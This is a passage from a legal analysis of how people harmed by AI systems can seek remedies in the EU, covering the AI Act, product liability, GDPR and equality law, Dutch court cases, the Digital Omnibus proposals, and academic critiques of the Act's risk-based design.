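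An explanation under Article 86 could help if it showed that the tool had marked her down for parental leave. She would still have to prove that she would have got the job. French law can compensate the loss of a real chance, but German law generally does not.

The supermarket's duty under Article 26 to tell applicants about the tool is a better basis for a claim, because it requires one party to give information to another. In Germany, the applicant may not need section 823(2), because a job application creates a legal relationship, and an employer that breaches its duties under it can be liable under section 280(1) of the Civil Code.

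However, a missing notice rarely causes a financial loss by itself, so she would usually do better to ask a court to order the supermarket to provide the information. Article 26 also requires the supermarket to follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the tool. These duties are less clearly owed to her because they concern the supermarket's internal organisation, but a breach could still help her prove negligence.

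If a public hospital skips the fundamental rights impact assessment required by Article 27 before using the ranking tool to recruit nurses, an unsuccessful applicant will struggle to claim damages. In *Leth* (2013), a woman who lived near Vienna airport sought compensation because the authorities had approved its expansion without an environmental impact assessment and her house had lost value. The Court of Justice held that the missing assessment did not in itself entitle her to compensation, and that she also had to show a causal link between it and her loss.

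The nurse would likewise have to show that an assessment would have changed the outcome of her application. She might instead ask a court to stop the hospital from using the tool until it has done the assessment. In *Wells* (2004), the Court let a resident rely on the duty to assess a quarry's environmental effects, and required the authorities to remedy their failure to do so, for instance by suspending the permit. But Article 27 gives applicants no role in the assessment, unlike environmental law, which gives the public one.

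### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make claims for damage caused by AI easier to prove. People would still have relied on national rules that require fault, because the directive would not have created a new right to compensation.

A court could have ordered a provider or deployer to disclose evidence about a high-risk system suspected of causing damage. The claimant would first have had to present enough facts to make her claim plausible. If the company had refused to comply, the court would have presumed that it had breached the relevant duty of care.

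In some cases, the court would also have presumed that the company's fault caused the AI system's output. If the applicant had proved that the software firm broke the data rules and that this had probably influenced her ranking, the firm would have had to disprove the link. The presumption would not have covered the link between a low ranking and a lost job. It would also have applied only to breaches of duties directly intended to protect against the damage in question, so the dispute about protective duties would have continued.

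The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Claimants therefore depend on national rules of evidence, which vary considerably. The withdrawal matters most to people with financial losses or discrimination claims, because the EU's other liability law does not cover those harms on their own.

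### The new Product Liability Directive

Directive 2024/2853 replaces the EU's product liability rules of 1985. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly includes software and AI systems. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. The directive protects anyone the product injures, not just the buyer.

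De Graaf and Veldt give the example of an insulin pump in which AI software in another country sets the dose. If an error sends the patient to hospital, the patient can claim compensation from the manufacturer. The court presumes a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement intended to protect against the kind of damage the patient suffered. A breach of the AI Act can therefore help the patient prove a defect. But the Act's high-risk rules for medical devices do not apply until August 2028, so until then the patient would have to rely on other safety requirements, such as those in medical device law.

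The directive also lets courts order manufacturers to disclose evidence if the claim is plausible. If a manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes a defect. A court can presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions.

Compensation is available for death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used professionally. Personal injury includes medically recognised damage to mental health. But according to the directive's recitals, discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss do not by themselves trigger liability. These are the main harms that people risk from most Annex III systems. The rejected job applicant therefore cannot use the directive to claim lost wages, even if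 she proves that the tool discriminated against her.

The woman in the fake nude picture might have a claim if the picture caused her a medically recognised illness. The recital on the new ban mentions lasting psychological harm, so she could argue that the ban is a safety requirement intended to protect against such an illness. A court would still have to accept that a prohibition in Article 5 counts as a product-safety requirement. Her colleague, who only used the app, would not be liable under the directive.

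### Representative actions

Article 110 adds the AI Act to the list of laws covered by the EU's 2020 directive on representative actions. Approved organisations, typically consumer associations, can therefore sue a business over a breach that harms or could harm consumers' collective interests. The 2026 amendments made Article 110 apply from the day they entered into force, 27 July, six days earlier than planned.

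An organisation can ask a court to stop the breach without proving that any consumer suffered a loss or that the business was at fault, so it does not need to identify the 50 women among the 780. Suppose a bank buys a new credit-scoring system in 2028 and lets untrained staff oversee it. A consumer association could ask for an order against the bank without showing which customers would otherwise have received a loan. Until the high-risk rules apply, associations can use the procedure to enforce other duties, for instance against a company that conceals that its chatbot is a machine.

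Organisations can also seek compensation, but only where EU or national law already makes it available, because the directive provides only a procedure for claiming it. If Article 26 gives a bank's customers no claim for damages, an association cannot obtain damages for them under Article 110 either.

The directive covers only consumers, meaning people who act outside their trade or profession, and only in their dealings with businesses. A job applicant or call-centre worker would probably not qualify, and neither would someone whom a public authority assesses for welfare benefits or asylum. Article 110 is therefore most useful for credit, insurance and consumer apps, and leaves out several of the areas in Annex III where people have most to lose.

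## Do data protection and equality law fill the gap?

People who cannot sue under the AI Act may still have a claim under another law. Recital 170 of the Act relies on this but does not list the laws that "already provide effective remedies".

Under the Court of Justice's test of effectiveness, national rules must not make it practically impossible or excessively difficult to exercise a right that EU law confers. Even an available remedy can fail this test, for example because claimants cannot get the evidence they need.

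The Charter rarely helps by itself. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, count only four Charter provisions on which the Court has decided whether individuals can rely on them directly. The Court ruled that they can rely on three, which concern discrimination, working time and court remedies, but not on the fourth, the right of workers to information and consultation. The main ordinary laws that might fill the gap are the GDPR and the EU's equality directives.

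### The GDPR beyond an explanation

The woman the bank refused because of someone else's phone bill can use Article 16 of the GDPR to have the bill removed from her file. The right to correction works well for facts but less well for judgments. In *Nowak* (2017), about an Irish accountancy exam, the Court held that a candidate's answers were his personal data but that he could not use the right to correction to fix the wrong ones. A job applicant could probably correct her years of experience if a ranking tool had misread them, but not a ranking she merely thinks is unfair.

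Article 21 of the GDPR lets people object to the use of their data on grounds relating to their own situation. The organisation must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. But the right applies only if the organisation's legal basis for using the data is a public task or its own legitimate interests. A bank that needs the data to decide on a loan contract can usually rely on a different legal basis.

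Article 22(3) is more useful after an automated refusal, because the woman can have a person review the decision, give her own view and contest the decision. Guidelines from the data protection authorities require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the result. But if a loan officer made the first decision with advice from AI, Article 22(3) does not entitle her to a second decision.

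Under Article 79 she can sue the bank in the country where she lives. If she claims compensation under Article 82, the bank escapes liability only if it proves that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. In the leading case on compensation, *Österreichische Post* (C-300/21, 2023), Austria's postal service had used an algorithm to estimate people's political preferences for targeted advertising. The algorithm linked one man to a party he wanted nothing to do with, and he claimed €1,000 for upset and loss of confidence, although the postal service had not passed the estimate on to anyone. The Court required proof of some damage, however slight, and left the amount of compensation to national law.

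In *Quirin Privatbank* (C-655/23, 2025), an employee of a German bank had sent a message about a job applicant's salary expectations to the wrong person, who knew the applicant. The Court held that fear or annoyance can be enough for compensation if the claimant proves these feelings and that the breach caused them. But it held that the GDPR itself gives no right to a court order against future breaches of this kind, although national law may provide one.

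Damages are often small. In a 2024 case about scraped Facebook profiles, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that €100 could be adequate for loss of control over data alone. Few people would pay a lawyer to find out how a ranking tool works if they could expect only that much in damages.

### Discrimination and the burden of proof

The GDPR gives the applicant access to her own data but not to other applicants' data. She needs equality law to challenge the gap between men and women.

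EU directives prohibit discrimination at work on grounds of sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. They also cover indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage. A tool that marks people down for career gaps could discriminate indirectly against women. The supermarket would then have to show that the rule serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. It would be responsible even though it bought the tool from someone else.

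The directives also ease the applicant's burden of proof. Once she establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. Suppose she learns that the tool shortlisted 270 of 1,000 men and 220 of 1,000 women with similar qualifications. A gap at least that large would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred, so a court might well ask the supermarket to explain it. Figures from a single store would usually cover too few applicants to suggest discrimination.

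An opaque system can count against an employer. In *Danfoss* (1989), women at a Danish company earned almost 7% less than men on average, and nobody could tell how the company calculated individual pay supplements. The Court held that because the pay system was so opaque, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. But the women's side had pay figures for a fairly large number of workers, and a rejected applicant normally has nothing comparable.

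In 2006, a German company advertised for an experienced software developer and rejected Galina Meister, a Russian-born systems engineer aged 45, without an interview. It advertised the job again and rejected her a second time. It gave no reasons. She suspected that the company had discriminated against her because of her sex, age and ethnic origin, and asked to see the file of whoever got the job.

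In *Meister* (C-415/10, 2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected job applicant had no right to find out whether the company had hired anyone. However, national courts must consider whether an employer's refusal to give any information, together with other facts, points to discrimination, which gives employers some reason to answer applicants' questions. The Court also considered it relevant that Meister had the right qualifications and had not been interviewed. The German Federal Labour Court still dismissed her claim in 2013 because it found too little evidence of discrimination.

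A successful claim under equality law can be worth more than one under the GDPR, and the applicant need not prove that she would have got the job. German law allows compensation of up to three months' salary even for applicants the employer would have rejected anyway. A woman who could show that the tool had marked her down for parental leave could therefore claim compensation without proving that she was one of the 50 women who missed the shortlist because of the gap.

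A Dutch student's complaint about exam software shows how the burden of proof can shift. Robin Pocornie said that a program for supervising online exams had trouble detecting her face because of her dark skin, so she had to sit with a lamp shining on her. In December 2022 the Dutch human rights institute found that she had presented enough evidence to presume discrimination, and that her university had to disprove it. The university produced log data from the exams, and in October 2023 the institute accepted that the program had not discriminated against her, though it criticised the university for handling her complaint carelessly. Although her discrimination claim failed, the university had to investigate a question that she could not have answered herself.

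### Courts in The Hague and Amsterdam

Dutch law lets organisations sue on behalf of the public in some cases, which has helped make the Netherlands an important place for litigation about algorithms. The best-known case concerns SyRI, a system that linked public bodies' data on matters such as tax, benefits and debts to flag people who might be committing fraud. The authorities used it in poorer neighbourhoods and kept the risk model secret. Civil rights groups and a trade union federation sued the state.

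On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court found the system too opaque for anyone to check properly. It left open whether a SyRI risk report counted as an automated decision under the GDPR. The state did not appeal, and the use of SyRI ended. The case supports recital 170, since existing law stopped a harmful system without the AI Act. But the claimants won only a general ruling against the legislation, with no compensation for the residents.

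Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola went to court in Amsterdam in 2020 with support from a British drivers' union. Six Uber drivers had asked how the company's systems affected their work, including prices, ratings and the matching of drivers with passengers. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered both companies to disclose specified personal data and meaningful information about certain automated decisions (Turki 2026, *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*).

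Another four drivers had lost their Uber accounts after the company's systems flagged them for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that it had not proved any meaningful human involvement in three of the four. Uber had not heard the drivers, and it could not show that its reviewers had enough information and authority to overturn the result. In October 2023 a lower court found that Uber had not fully complied with the ruling and owed €584,000 in penalty payments.

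These judgments show that workers can enforce the GDPR against a large company, but the drivers needed almost three years and the support of an organisation to obtain information about their own work.

In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled for Danny Mekić, a researcher whose account on the social network X had become hard to find in searches. An automated system had flagged one of his posts, which linked to an article on EU plans to combat child abuse material. The court held that X had broken both the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, partly because it had not properly explained the restriction. Mekić could challenge the restriction only because he had noticed it.

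The effects of Facebook's advertising system are even harder to see. When researchers placed test job advertisements on Facebook, it showed those for receptionists almost entirely to women. In February 2025 the Dutch human rights institute found that Facebook's owner, Meta, had discriminated by sex in deciding who saw which advertisements. Organisations brought the case. A man who is never shown an advertisement for a receptionist job gets no rejection letter that might prompt him to complain. The institute's decisions are not binding, so a victim would still need a court to order compensation.

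### Stronger rights in single fields

Some newer EU laws give people more than the GDPR does, but only in one area of life.

| Law | Who benefits | What it adds | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) | People who work through digital platforms, whether employed or self-employed | A human must take any decision to suspend or close an account; written reasons; a review with an answer within two weeks | Member states had until 2 December 2026 to adopt national rules |
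| Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) | Consumers who apply for a loan | A review even if an officer used the score only as advice; notice of automated processing when the lender refuses a loan | 20 November 2026 |
| Digital Services Act, Article 54 | Users of online platforms and other intermediary services | Compensation for loss caused by a breach of the provider's duties | 17 February 2024 |

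The Platform Work Directive is the most complete of the three. If a review finds that a decision infringed a courier's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks or, if that is impossible, pay adequate compensation. Courts must be able to order the platform to disclose evidence, including confidential evidence. Platforms may not use automated systems to process data on workers' emotional states or to predict whether they will join a union. Uber drivers who lose their accounts in future should need far less litigation to get an answer.

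The supermarket's employees and job applicants can't use any of this. *Worker data rights under the GDPR and beyond*, a report from FES, a German foundation close to the Social Democrats, cites a 2024 survey showing that algorithmic management influenced the work of 42.3% of EU workers. Most of them do not work for a platform.

The Consumer Credit Directive also bans lenders from using social network data to assess creditworthiness, and it prohibits discrimination on any ground listed in Article 21 of the Charter. Without the second rule, EU law would protect borrowers mainly against discrimination based on sex, race and nationality, since the directives on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation apply only to work.

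Users who rely on Article 54 of the Digital Services Act still have to prove the breach, the damage and the link between them under national law. Unlike people seeking compensation under the AI Act, they do not have to argue that the legislators meant to give them a claim.

### The Council of Europe's convention on AI

The Council of Europe, a separate organisation with 46 member countries, oversees the convention on which the SyRI judgment rested. People can take a state to its court in Strasbourg after exhausting national remedies. In *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), which Lewis and colleagues cite, the court found a violation after Moscow police used facial recognition to track down a lone protester on the metro. People can only bring claims there against states, so they cannot bring one directly against a bank or a supermarket.

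In September 2024 the organisation opened a treaty for signature, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. Article 14 requires countries to provide accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations that result from AI. Where appropriate, affected people should receive enough information to contest a decision that AI made or "substantially informed", and in some cases the use of the system itself. They must also be able to complain to an authority.

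On paper, the treaty is broader than the AI Act. It covers any system that could significantly affect human rights, whereas Article 86 covers only listed systems, and it links information to the possibility of contesting a decision. But a country has to provide remedies only to the extent that its international obligations already require them. Countries may also choose whether to apply the treaty's principles directly to private companies or deal with those companies through other measures.

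The EU, the United States and the United Kingdom signed the treaty on the first day. It enters into force three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, and by the end of 2025 it was not yet in force. Even once it is, a rejected applicant would need national or EU legislation that lets them enforce Article 14 against an employer.

### People whom these laws miss

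People can use any of these remedies only if they know or suspect that AI was involved. The GDPR requires companies to tell people in advance about fully automated decisions, but not generally about a score that a recruiter consults. From December 2027, the AI Act will require notice in many of these cases, but not for older systems that remain unchanged. In the meantime, an applicant can ask an employer for her data even if she only suspects that AI was used.

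Some decisions affect people without using any data about them. A program that assigns police patrols to districts on the basis of crime statistics may not process personal data. If so, a resident whom officers stop every week would have no GDPR claim over the program. Equality law can sometimes help. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had mounted its meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district, where residents could not read them, but at normal height in other districts. The Court of Justice allowed a shopkeeper who was not Roma to rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination, because she suffered the same disadvantage as her neighbours.

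EU equality law applies only if the disadvantaged group has some connection to a protected characteristic. An insurer's model might set higher prices for people who fill in forms at night. Many of them might be shift workers, whom the law does not protect as such. An algorithm can create thousands of groups like this, most of which nobody would recognise as groups.

Equality bodies can partly make up for the lack of individual claimants. Two directives from 2024, which had to be implemented by June 2026, require member states to let equality bodies take part in court cases. But member states can choose what form this takes, and not every body will be able to sue in its own name on behalf of people who don't know they have suffered discrimination.

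The cost of bringing a case affects nearly everyone else. FES found that workplace data rights are widely underenforced and that countries differ sharply in how they combine the GDPR with their own labour laws. It wants every country to implement Article 80 of the GDPR in full. Member states can decide whether a union or other organisation may bring a case without a mandate from an individual. An organisation that can do so spreads the cost over many people, and no single worker has to confront their employer.

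### Can claimants use the Act's paperwork?

The AI Act could help most with the difficulty of proof, because companies will have to keep test results and logs. Before the Act, a firm could truthfully tell a court that it had never compared its system's results for men and women.

The Act lets a market surveillance authority demand these documents, but not the applicant. The authority can even obtain a copy of the system's code, as Lewis and colleagues point out, but she cannot count on seeing what it finds. She therefore depends on a court order, and national disclosure rules differ. Irish courts can order parties to search for and hand over whole categories of relevant documents. German courts usually expect a claimant to identify the document and explain why it matters. The Act helps claimants do this by prescribing what the technical file must contain.

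The applicant faces two practical obstacles. The applicant would normally sue the supermarket, but the software firm holds the technical file. The supermarket has only the instructions for use, which may not include separate results for men and women.

The other obstacle is timing. Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months. In Germany a rejected applicant normally has two months to claim compensation from the employer and another three to go to court. If she uses all five months, the supermarket could lawfully delete the logs a month later, probably before a judge has looked at the case. She should therefore ask the supermarket to keep the logs when she first makes her claim.

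Better records also help defendants, as the university's log data did in the Dutch exam case. This is good if the defendant did not discriminate. But a firm may also cite its own 80% threshold as proof that the remaining gap between men and women is acceptable. Courts should give that argument little weight, because the firm chose the threshold itself and equality law has its own test of justification.

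The documentation duties therefore make it easier to win a case already in court, but they are much less help to someone still trying to find out whether she has a case.

### The pending changes to the GDPR

Her main tool for that purpose is the GDPR's right of access, which the EU may narrow. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), proposed that November alongside the separate Digital Omnibus on AI, would amend the GDPR and other laws. It is still under negotiation.

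Under current law, people do not have to explain why they want their data. In *FT v DW* (2023), a patient who suspected his dentist of malpractice asked for his file, and the Court of Justice held that he was entitled to a free first copy even if he wanted it for a lawsuit. The Commission's proposal would let companies resist requests made for purposes other than data protection. An employer could then argue, often correctly, that a rejected applicant wanted evidence for a discrimination case. The law firm Arendt's *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus* lists the power to refuse or charge for "manifestly unfounded or excessive" requests among the changes, but the GDPR already contains that power, and the proposal adds the person's motive as a consideration.

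The Commission also wants to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR. At present, a company that claims it needs an automated decision for a contract may have to explain why a human could not make the decision equally well. Under the proposal, the company's claim would no longer fail just because a human could make the decision. The article would also list the conditions under which companies may make automated decisions, instead of beginning with a person's right not to be subject to them. This is closer to how the AI Act is written. People could still demand human review under Article 22(3).

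Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec, two researchers at the European Trade Union Institute, applied the proposal to four past cases of data abuse at work, including those against Uber and Ola. According to Turki, they concluded that it would have made it harder for the drivers to obtain their data and easier for Uber to argue that it needed automated fraud detection. This is a prediction by researchers from the trade union movement, and a court might interpret the new wording narrowly. But their basic point is sound, since the drivers used access requests to prepare for the kind of dispute that the proposal treats as a reason to refuse such requests.

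EU governments have softened parts of the proposal. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), their first compromise text appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their final position on 21 October 2026, which may differ from that draft. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the governments kept the present definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow. A narrower definition would have weakened every right in the GDPR, because those rights apply only to personal data. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position.

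The governments did agree to make it easier to train AI on personal data. In noyb's *AI*, a statement published two days later, the privacy campaigner Max Schrems called the result a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. The organisation reads the text as a general permission for AI companies, with no safeguards beyond the existing ones. Rudl says more cautiously that the text allows training where a company has a legitimate interest, and that it keeps the right to object. On either reading, people would have to object to something they may not know is happening.

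Parliament does not yet have a position. Its members tabled more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and online privacy, which noyb's *Ranking* analyses. In October 2026 they expected to agree by February, after which negotiations with the governments could begin. In December the employers' organisation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that talks in Parliament had paused because of disagreements within its largest group, the centre-right EPP. Until the institutions agree, applicants and drivers can keep using access requests to prepare a lawsuit.

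## Is the lack of individual rights a flaw or a sensible division of labour?

The gaps in data protection and equality law do not prove that the AI Act is badly designed. The legislators could reasonably have decided that the Act should prevent harm while other laws compensate for it, and they can amend those laws if the compensation is inadequate.

Many scholars think the problem is more fundamental. Ruschemeier and Bareis, in *Searching for Harmonised Rules*, trace most of the Act's shortcomings to its attempt to protect fundamental rights by assessing the risks of products, while also building a competitive AI market. *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* argues that the EU weakened human rights protection when it moved away from the GDPR's approach.

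### Can a right be a risk?

Suppose a city uses an AI system to look for fraud among 20,000 people on benefits. The system wrongly stops payments to one person in 1,000, so 20 people each lose €900 before an official corrects the mistake. The average loss across all 20,000 people is 90 cents. A provider that judges risk by averages could call this acceptable, especially if the system also catches a lot of fraud.

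A right, however, belongs to each person separately. Each of the 20 people can ask why the city stopped their money, and the city can't answer by pointing to the 19,980 correct results. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) describes a fundamental mismatch between product-safety law and fundamental rights, whose protection relies on proportionality assessments that aim to protect each individual as far as possible.

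The Charter also allows limits on rights, which makes the contrast less sharp. Under Article 52(1), a limit must have a basis in law, serve a public interest or protect other people's rights, and be necessary and proportionate. It must also respect the essence of the right, as Lewis and colleagues point out. The city may therefore check claims for fraud, and the Charter does not guarantee that the city will never make a mistake.

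*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) builds on this similarity and interprets the Act as two rounds of balancing. The first weighs the possible harm to fundamental rights against the purpose of the system, which explains why the Act bans emotion recognition at work but allows it for medical or safety reasons. The second weighs the remaining risk against the burden of regulation on companies and authorities. Depending on the result, the legislator bans the system, imposes requirements or leaves it alone.

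The Act defines risk as a "combination" of probability and severity, and Gasiola and colleagues argue that this cannot simply mean multiplying the two. In the city's case, multiplication produces the 90 cents, which matches nobody's actual experience. They propose that an assessor first ask how badly it hurts someone to lose a month's benefits, and only then how often it happens. They think no purpose can outweigh the harm if a system interferes with the core of a right.

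This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can weigh a fundamental right, but it does not settle who should do the weighing or who they must justify it to. In a dispute under Article 52, the city must justify its decision to the person who brought the case. Under Article 9 of the AI Act, the provider weighs the risks for everyone in advance and shows its reasoning only to an authority that asks.

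The 20 people need reasons and a correction more than an error rate of zero, and they can normally get both by appealing under national law. But the job applicant whom the ranking tool placed 400th has no general right to appeal a supermarket's decision, so the objection is stronger for private decisions than for public ones.

Providers also have some choice in how they measure risk. The city's system has a 0.1% chance of wrongly cutting off any one claimant, but it is almost certain to wrongly cut off somebody. The Act does not specify which of these probabilities counts. If the provider tests the system on only 500 cases, there is a 61% chance that it will find no errors, and it could then estimate the error rate as zero. A more cautious estimate from the same 500 cases would allow for an error rate of up to 0.6%, or 120 people in this city.

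Gasiola and colleagues call choosing a convenient method "risk hacking" and recommend that assessors estimate risk under several interpretations. They note that the Commission has not presented a specific method for calculating risk. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) calls the design of such methods the "elephant in the room" of the Act.

### The pace of technology, the regulatory lens and institutional habit

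Almada and Petit (2025) argue in *The EU AI Act* that combining product safety and fundamental rights can fail if it ignores the structural differences between the two traditions. In an early summary, they warned that people might get too little of both. They organise their criticism around three themes from research on law and technology: the pacing problem, the regulatory lens and institutional path dependence.

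Technology changes faster than law, which is known as the pacing problem. The Commission's 2021 proposal, for example, had no special rules for general-purpose models, and the legislators had to add them during the negotiations. Product-safety law addresses this problem by leaving the details to standards, which are easier to update, but the standards for AI are also late.

The list of high-risk uses can also fall behind. *Risks Without Rights?* (Rangone and Megale, 2025) discusses a field that the list leaves out, AI that helps write laws. The Brazilian city of Porto Alegre approved an ordinance written with ChatGPT, and authorities in the EU, Britain and the United States have used or tested software that sorts responses to public consultations. If such software grouped the objections of small bakeries with those of supermarket chains, officials might never notice that the two want different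 things.

Annex III does not cover these uses. The Commission can add uses by itself only within the eight existing areas, so Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to add a new area. Rangone and Megale think a new approach to risk is unrealistic and recommend voluntary codes of conduct and national rules for public authorities.

Generally worded rights can remain useful for longer than lists. The Court of Justice could apply the GDPR's right to information about automated decisions to modern credit scoring without a change to the text. But rights can also fail to cover new developments. The bakery owner has received no decision to contest, so a right to an explanation or a human review would not help her. Ruschemeier and Bareis similarly think the GDPR is reaching its limits with predictive and generative AI because it regulates individual uses of an identifiable person's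 data.

The idea of a regulatory lens is that a law's perspective affects which problems its drafters and enforcers notice. People who work in product safety look for a defect in an object and a manufacturer who can fix it. They will ask how accurate the supermarket's ranking tool is, but may not ask whether a computer should rank applicants at all. Almada and Petit's 2023 version uses the phrase "a mismatch between means and ends" instead of the lens. That phrase states the concern more bluntly, since the EU chose to protect rights with a method for making goods safe.

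Regulators enforcing any law can miss problems outside its focus. Data protection authorities, for example, look for personal data and may overlook a program that sends police patrols to certain districts without using such data. This is a reason to have laws with different focuses, and it supports the Act's defenders as long as the other laws actually apply.

Organisations tend to keep using the methods they already know (institutional path dependence). According to *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024), nobody had used the CE mark to attest that a product complies with fundamental rights before the AI Act. Many of the people who must now do this come from product testing or telecoms regulation. They know how to check a file for missing test results, but may find it harder to recognise when a complete file describes an unfair system.

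The Act tries to counter this by involving equality bodies and other rights institutions through Article 77, which required every member state to name these institutions by 2 November 2024. Italy missed the deadline, as Paolucci wrote on the legal site EU Law Live. Habits can change, and inspectors might learn a good deal from a few years of joint work with equality bodies, but only in countries where that work has begun.

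### Who decides what is acceptable?

In *The European Union's AI Act*, Smuha and Yeung object most strongly to letting companies judge which risks to rights are acceptable, because the people who would suffer the harm might disagree. Public authorities react only when they have grounds for suspicion. Scholars call this kind of system "meta-regulation", because the law regulates how companies regulate themselves.

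Article 9(3) limits a provider's task to risks it can reasonably reduce. Smuha and Yeung point out that a provider could read this as permission to ignore all other risks. They think the Act's aims better support another reading, under which a provider may not sell a system at all if it poses an unacceptable risk that the provider cannot reduce. A company with a product to launch will probably prefer the first reading, and no outsider will normally check its choice before the sale.

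Critics of self-assessment cite a 2018 study of toys by Derek Larson and Sara Jordan. Over two years, toy recalls were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU, where most manufacturers assess their own toys, than in the United States, which requires independent testing. But recalls also depend on how hard inspectors look and what each jurisdiction's rules require, so better inspections in the EU could explain part of the difference.

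Independent testing can also fail, as the breast implant case showed. Whether people should have rights is a separate question from whether toys or ranking tools need outside testing. For example, requiring a public licence for every hiring tool would address much of Smuha and Yeung's objection, but it would not give applicants a legal claim.

*The European Union's AI Settlement*, by Gauci, a lawyer in Malta, draws on work by Yiyang Mei and Matthew Sag and compares the AI Act with other EU laws on risk. Environmental law requires the authorities to assess a large project before approving it, and allows the public to take part. The money-laundering rules require banks to assess and document their own risks and report suspicious transactions. Gauci finds the AI Act closer to the money-laundering rules. He advises companies to prepare evidence for inspectors instead of waiting for courts to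 develop case law on rights.

Gauci also contrasts the Act's fundamental rights impact assessment with the GDPR's data protection impact assessment. If a data protection impact assessment shows that a high risk remains, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before going ahead, and the authority can stop the plan. Under Article 27 of the AI Act, a hospital only has to notify the market surveillance authority of its results. The difference is real but smaller than Gauci suggests, because under the GDPR the organisation itself judges whether the remaining risk is high, and if it decides the risk is not high, it need not consult the authority.

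### The case for prevention

One defence of the Act is that many people do not or cannot use individual rights. In a 2019 Eurobarometer survey, about two-thirds of respondents had heard of the GDPR's right of access, but fewer than one in five had used it. Going beyond an access request takes time, confidence and often a lawyer, and someone who has just lost their benefits may have none of these.

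In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority spent years wrongly treating parents as fraudsters and demanding that they repay large sums, often because of small errors. One of the authority's risk models used applicants' nationality. Tens of thousands of families suffered. The parents could go to court, and many did, but until October 2019 the highest administrative court upheld demands for full repayment. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data in December 2021, long after families had lost savings and homes.

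These parents' rights did not protect them. An assessor who examined the model before its introduction could have objected to the nationality data, but might not have questioned the harsh repayment rule, which had little to do with AI. Checks on technology can prevent harm only to the extent that the technology causes it.

Many harms also become visible only across a group. Suppose 40 employers use the ranking tool, and 1,000 women apply to each. If the employers shortlist 22% of the women and 27% of equally qualified men, about 2,000 women miss a shortlist because of the gap. If the provider closes the gap before it sells the tool, all 2,000 benefit without doing anything. If instead one in a hundred sued and won, 20 would receive compensation, and the rest would probably never find out what had happened.

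Nobody expects lift passengers to protect themselves by suing over faulty brakes. Ruschemeier and Bareis also see AI regulation as regulation of power, much of it held by a few large technology companies. Correcting one person's credit score does not reduce that power.

The Act may also strengthen people's position indirectly. Verfassungsblog's *The Hidden Reach of the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act makes the Charter apply and brings EU principles of procedural justice into national administrative law. A citizen in dispute with a public office over a high-risk system might therefore be able to insist on a fair procedure under EU law, even where national law offers less protection. This would not help someone rejected by a private company.

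The case for prevention is strong, but it assumes that the provider closes the gap. If the provider judges the gap acceptable, the 2,000 women depend on an inspector to disagree. Individual claims can also support prevention, because a company that expects them has another reason to test its product properly.

### What the GDPR's record shows

Defenders of the Act can point out that the GDPR's long list of rights has not led to exemplary enforcement. According to the Commission's 2024 report on the regulation, data protection authorities receive more than 100,000 complaints a year, and the median time to handle one ranged from one to twelve months, depending on the country. By the time of the report, the authorities had imposed more than 6,680 fines, totalling about €4.2 billion. The campaign group noyb calculated from official figures for 2018 to 2023 that only about 1.3% of cases led to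 a fine.

The last figure makes the record look worse than it is, because many complaints end when a company hands over the data or deletes them, which may be all the person wanted. Large cases against technology companies are the bigger problem. On the day the GDPR began to apply in May 2018, noyb filed complaints about Facebook and Instagram on behalf of two people. The Irish authority took a more lenient view of the law than the European Data Protection Board, which overruled it. The authority announced its final decisions in January 2023, with fines of €390 million.

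This record does not clearly favour the AI Act's approach. The wait of more than four and a half years was due to delay at a public authority, and the AI Act relies on public authorities even more. The two complainants could at least insist on a decision, which Article 85 of the AI Act does not guarantee.

Complaints can also have effects far beyond the person who makes them. In 2013 Max Schrems, then an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish data protection authority about Facebook's transfers of his data to the United States, relying on the 1995 directive that preceded the GDPR. The authority refused to investigate, so he went to court. In 2015 the Court of Justice struck down the arrangement that thousands of companies used for such transfers. His case is unusual, but a persistent complainant can occasionally get this kind of result if they can challenge an authority's inaction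 in court.

The lesson for the AI Act is mostly about how to design a right to complain, which is much more useful if the authority has to answer and the complainant can challenge the answer.

### The critics who find the Act too demanding

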